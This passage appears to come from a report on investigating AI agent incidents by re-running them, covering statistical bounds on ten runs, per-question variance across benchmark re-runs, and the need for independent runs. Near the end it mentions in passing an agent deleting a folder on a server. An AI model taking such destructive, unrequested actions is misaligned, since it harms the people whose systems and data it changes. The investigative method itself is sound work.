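The BEA's set of similar flights is the closest thing to re-runs of Air France 447, but those flights had different crews and conditions. Even a simulator cannot properly repeat a surprise. Landman and colleagues used the surprise stall only once per pilot, and a pilot already deceived by the story about motion illusions would probably be on guard the next time, whereas an AI agent would not remember the first attempt.

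Ten runs are still not many. Mehta gives a bound for how far the measured share of the most common answer may be from the true share. With 95% confidence, the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2k}}$$

where *k* is the number of runs. For ten runs this is 0.43, and for twenty it is 0.30. Agent A chose the backups in nine runs out of ten, so the bound guarantees only that it would choose them at least 47% of the time in the long run. This is a worst case, and the actual gap is usually smaller.

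An agent with a steady overall score may still be quite unpredictable on the task that went wrong, so that task still needs repeating. In one case in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, the total score varied between re-runs with a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points, but 59% of the individual questions changed between right and wrong.

The runs must also be independent. Mehta's agents searched a fixed set of documents, so no run could affect the next. An agent that deletes a folder changes the server, and unless someone restores it, the task is different on the next run. Restoring a test server is easy, but after a real incident an investigator may have to rebuild websites, accounts and other agents' messages as they were at the time, and any mistake could change what the agent does.
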